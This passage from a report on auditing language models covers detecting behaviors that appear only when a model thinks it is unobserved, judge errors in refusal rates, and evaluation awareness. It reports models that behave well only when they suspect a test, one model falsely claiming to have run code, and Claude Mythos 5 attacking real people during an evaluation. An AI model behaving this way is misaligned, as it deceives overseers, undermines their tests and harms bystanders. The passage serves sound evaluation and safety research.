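Researchers first built five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten existing attacks couldn't distinguish these from matching models without the hidden behavior, but limited-parameter fine-tuning could. The researchers then applied this method to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which on rare prompts claims to have run code that it has no way of running. With fine-tuning limited to 5 percent of the weights, R was 0.64 for this behavior and 0.00 for both lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, which a large search had never found in the model.

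The share of weights has to be right, because the model learns nothing with too few and everything with too many. The tester also needs a suspected behavior and a suitable control, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. Still, it could help testers decide whether a clean result means the behavior is absent or only that the test lacked its trigger. If the method points to a hidden behavior, testers could then look for the trigger with prompt editing and searches.

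### What the results can hide

Any test covers only the cues that a person or program tried. If a behavior never appears in n randomly chosen prompts, its rate on prompts from that source is probably below about 3/n, so 3,000 prompts without the behavior suggest a rate below 0.1 percent. But a trigger that occurs in one prompt in 100,000 has only a 3 percent chance of appearing in those 3,000. The calculation also doesn't apply to prompts from another source, such as a new product built on the same model.

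#### Errors in scoring

Most large tests use a model to judge the answers, and its mistakes affect the results. If r is the true refusal rate, m the share of refusals that the judge overlooks, and f the share of other answers that it wrongly counts as refusals, then

observed rate = r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f = f + r(1 − m − f).

Suppose m and f are both 5 percent. In the invented example, the 2 percent rate for harmless, plain requests then becomes 6.8 percent, more than three times the true rate. The effects of intent and wording both shrink by a tenth, to about 51 and 33 percentage points.

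The judge's errors are more misleading when their rate differs between groups of prompts. Suppose the judge wrongly counts 15 percent of helpful answers as refusals when a harmless request is worded alarmingly, but only 5 percent when it is worded plainly. A model that never refuses harmless requests will then seem to react to wording. Researchers should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions from every group.

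Mistakes in labeling the prompts have a similar effect. Neuwinger and colleagues' experts agreed with only 65 percent of the "benign" labels they checked. If the experts were right, a model with perfect judgment would have refused the other 35 percent of those requests, and a tester would have recorded each refusal as a false trigger.

#### Features that change together

An edit meant to change one feature often changes others. Rewriting a harmful request in calm words may also make it longer, vaguer or more polite. One safeguard is to make the same change in several unrelated ways, as CHIVE did with four pairs of names for Gemma's function. Another is to measure the effect of rewordings that should make no difference. If one of these changes the refusal rate by 15 points, a 20-point effect from removing alarming words isn't very convincing.

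Some features are hard to separate even in principle. Harm is often harder to recognize when it is plainly worded, so the 60 percent refusal rate in the example might mean that the model failed to recognize some requests as harmful, rather than that it relies on alarming words. To find out, the tester could ask the model in a separate conversation whether each request would help someone do harm. If the model answers yes for requests it complied with, the problem is probably how it uses its judgment of harm. If it answers no, it needs a better understanding of harm more than a different trigger.

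### When a model notices the test

A learned trigger can include signs that a prompt is a test. A model might behave well only when a prompt looks like an evaluation, for example because it poses an unusually neat dilemma. Every prompt in an ordinary test could have such signs, so the tester would have no group of prompts without them to compare. The test would then have the same gap as the training data, with one feature present in every example.

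Leading models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company reported little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A judge using interpretability tools identified these links, and Karvonen and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about causal claims based on such tools.

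Editing the prompt can measure part of this effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Adding the line reduced the rate at which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34 to 7 percent, but the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also measures the effect of making a test more obvious, whereas a tester would most like to know how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test at all.

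More realistic tests should help. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company. Models considered that they might be in a test much less often there than in a standard auditing tool. The simulation predates Mythos 5.2, however, and newer models may recognize it more easily.

Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behavior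 as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behavior from a model that suspects a test deserves less trust, because the suspicion may have triggered it.
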